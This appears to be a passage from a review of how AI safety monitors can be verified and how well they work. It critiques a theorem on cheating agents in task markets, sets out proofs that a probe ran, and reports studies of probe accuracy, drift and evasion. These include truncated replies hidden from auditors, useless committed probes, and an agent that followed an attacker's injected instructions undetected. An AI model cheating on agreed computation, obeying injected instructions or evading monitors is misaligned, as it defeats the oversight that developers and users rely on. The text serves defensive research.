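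### A theorem about two external devices

Guo also claims that trustworthy markets of AI agents need both cryptographic verification and mechanism design, here meaning auction rules that reward honest bids. In the model, *n* agents bid for *m* tasks and can cheat in two ways. An agent may run a less demanding computation than agreed, which lowers the quality of the result by a fraction Δ. It may also, with probability *ε*, misstate its abilities to get a task that suits it.

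If every task is worth *V*, the theorem gives these losses, apart from constant factors:

- without verification, *m* × Δ × *V*
- with verification but no mechanism design, *n* × *ε* × *V*
- with both, (*ε* + e^−*κ*) × *V*, where *κ* is the security level of the proofs and e^−*κ* is negligible

For 10 agents and 100 tasks worth $100 each, with Δ = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.16 (roughly Guo's figure for GPT-4), the loss is $1,000 without verification and $160 without mechanism design. With both, the final formula gives $16. But the line before it in the proof has *n* × *ε* instead of *ε*, which gives $160 again. The final formula drops *n* as if it were a constant, although the formula for the market without mechanism design keeps it.

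The improvement in this proof comes entirely from verification. To show that mechanism design helps, Guo would have to show that agents misstate their abilities more often without it, but the proof uses the same *ε* in both cases.

The result for verification also depends on strong assumptions. The $1,000 loss occurs only if every agent cheats on every task, and Guo notes that it shrinks in proportion if fewer do. The market runs only once, so agents have no reputation to lose, and Guo leaves open whether reputation could replace verification in a repeated market. The welfare measure adds up the value of the tasks and ignores fairness and risk. The formula for the market with both devices treats the hash function as perfectly random, though Guo estimates that dropping this assumption would change little.

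Both of the theorem's devices are external. The auction changes what agents earn from their bids, and the proof checks that they ran the agreed computation. An agent that bids honestly and runs the agreed model would satisfy both, even if the model then gave harmful advice. Repairing the theorem would therefore not settle whether AI systems need internal constraints.

### Proving that a monitor ran

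An external proof could show outsiders that an internal monitor is in use. A common type of monitor is a probe, a small classifier that multiplies each activation in one layer by a weight and adds up the results. If the activations are 2, −1 and 3 and the probe's weights are 1, 2 and 1, the score is 2 − 2 + 3 = 3. If the alarm threshold is 2.5, the probe raises an alarm because the score is above it.

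A proof that the probe ran could work like this:

1. The developer publishes commitments to the model and to the probe, including its threshold and the layer it reads.
2. For each answer, the developer proves that the committed model produced it and commits to the activations in that layer.
3. The developer proves that the committed probe gives these same activations a score below the threshold.
4. The receiving system, such as the bank's gateway, rejects any answer without a valid proof.

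Both proofs must refer to the same activations, or the developer could run the probe on a different, harmless text. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that proves each layer separately and commits to the activations passed between layers, so a proof about the probe could refer to one of these commitments. The extra computation should be small. A probe that reads 4,096 activations needs 4,096 multiplications, while a model with 7 billion weights needs about 7 billion for each token.

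An outsider would learn that the developer had not switched the monitor off to save money, raised the threshold for an important customer or swapped in a weaker probe. The probe itself could stay secret, which makes it harder for attackers to design inputs that evade it. But secrecy lets a developer commit to a useless probe, such as one whose threshold is so high that it never raises an alarm. To rule this out, an independent tester would have to examine the committed probe, or the developer would have to prove the probe's score on a test that others wrote.

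The proof also has to cover the whole reply. *Sable* (2026) points out that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as complete, so a provider could give an auditor only the part before an alarm. Sable's own proofs cover the point where the reply ends, but they are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. The proof should also cover the model that customers use, since a converted version may have different activations. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove inference in the floating-point arithmetic that providers run.

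Commercial use lags behind research. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs of inference. In research, *ExpProof* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs for a related claim, that an explanation of a secret model's decision was computed correctly.

Trusted hardware can do a similar job with much less computation. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that attests that an agent's answer passed through a particular open-source guardrail, which checks text instead of activations. Running on trusted hardware made the guardrails and the agent's replies 25% to 38% slower, and the server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one. Users could check an attestation in 5 milliseconds.

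Jin and colleagues warn against presenting this as a proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails, recognised only 54% of unsafe texts in their test, and a dishonest developer can study an open-source guardrail to find ways around it. In the experiments, the attested program also called Llama Guard through an outside API. The attestation covered the request but not which model answered it, so users still had to trust the API provider.

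Future versions could run the model and its monitor together on trusted hardware. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) attests properties of language models on a protected processor and GPU, with less than 11% overhead for common operations.

An auditor with access to the model could also re-run the monitor and compare its verdicts. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how often rounding differences change a probe's verdict. Only 0.076% of verdicts changed when the model read the same prompt, but 12.9% changed when it regenerated a reply and the text came out differently. Auditors should therefore run the monitor on the recorded text instead of generating a new reply. Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam, so safety monitors may give different figures.

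### How well monitors detect misconduct

A monitor can look accurate in tests and still be of little use in practice. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe on an agent that read data containing an attacker's instructions. Given a random safe attempt and a random unsafe one, the probe scored the unsafe one higher 92% of the time. But with a threshold set in advance for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the attacker's instructions at least once.

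Gao had planned for at least 40 cases and considers 38 too few for a firm conclusion. Still, if the cases were independent, a probe that catches more than about 8% of such cases would rarely miss all 38. In two other settings, monitors that combined activations with the visible text did much better, catching 64% of high-stakes requests and correctly predicting 72% of refusals at the same intended false-alarm rate.

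False alarms add up over long tasks, as they do over repeated audits. If each of ten independent steps has a 5% chance of a false alarm, false alarms will interrupt about 40% of harmless tasks.

Suppose one in 10,000 requests is dangerous, and a monitor catches 64% of these with a 5% false-alarm rate. Among a million requests, it catches 64 dangerous ones, misses 36 and raises about 50,000 false alarms. A proof can show that the monitor checked all million requests, but it does not help find the 36 that the monitor missed.

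Probes can also become less accurate after deployment. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) notes that this can happen on new kinds of data even if the model stays the same. Updating the model can also reduce accuracy. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small models, updated the models and tested the unchanged probes again. Rounding the weights to lower precision caused a large drop in accuracy in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. Further training caused a large drop in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for private information lost the most accuracy, while those for refusals were fairly stable.

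Duan could repair the damaged probes without new labelled examples by adjusting for the shift in activations. In a targeted test, this fixed all 111 cases that needed repair. A developer that updates its model should therefore test the monitor again, repair it if necessary and publish a new commitment. If it skips these steps, its proofs will still correctly show that the committed monitor ran, even if the monitor no longer detects much.
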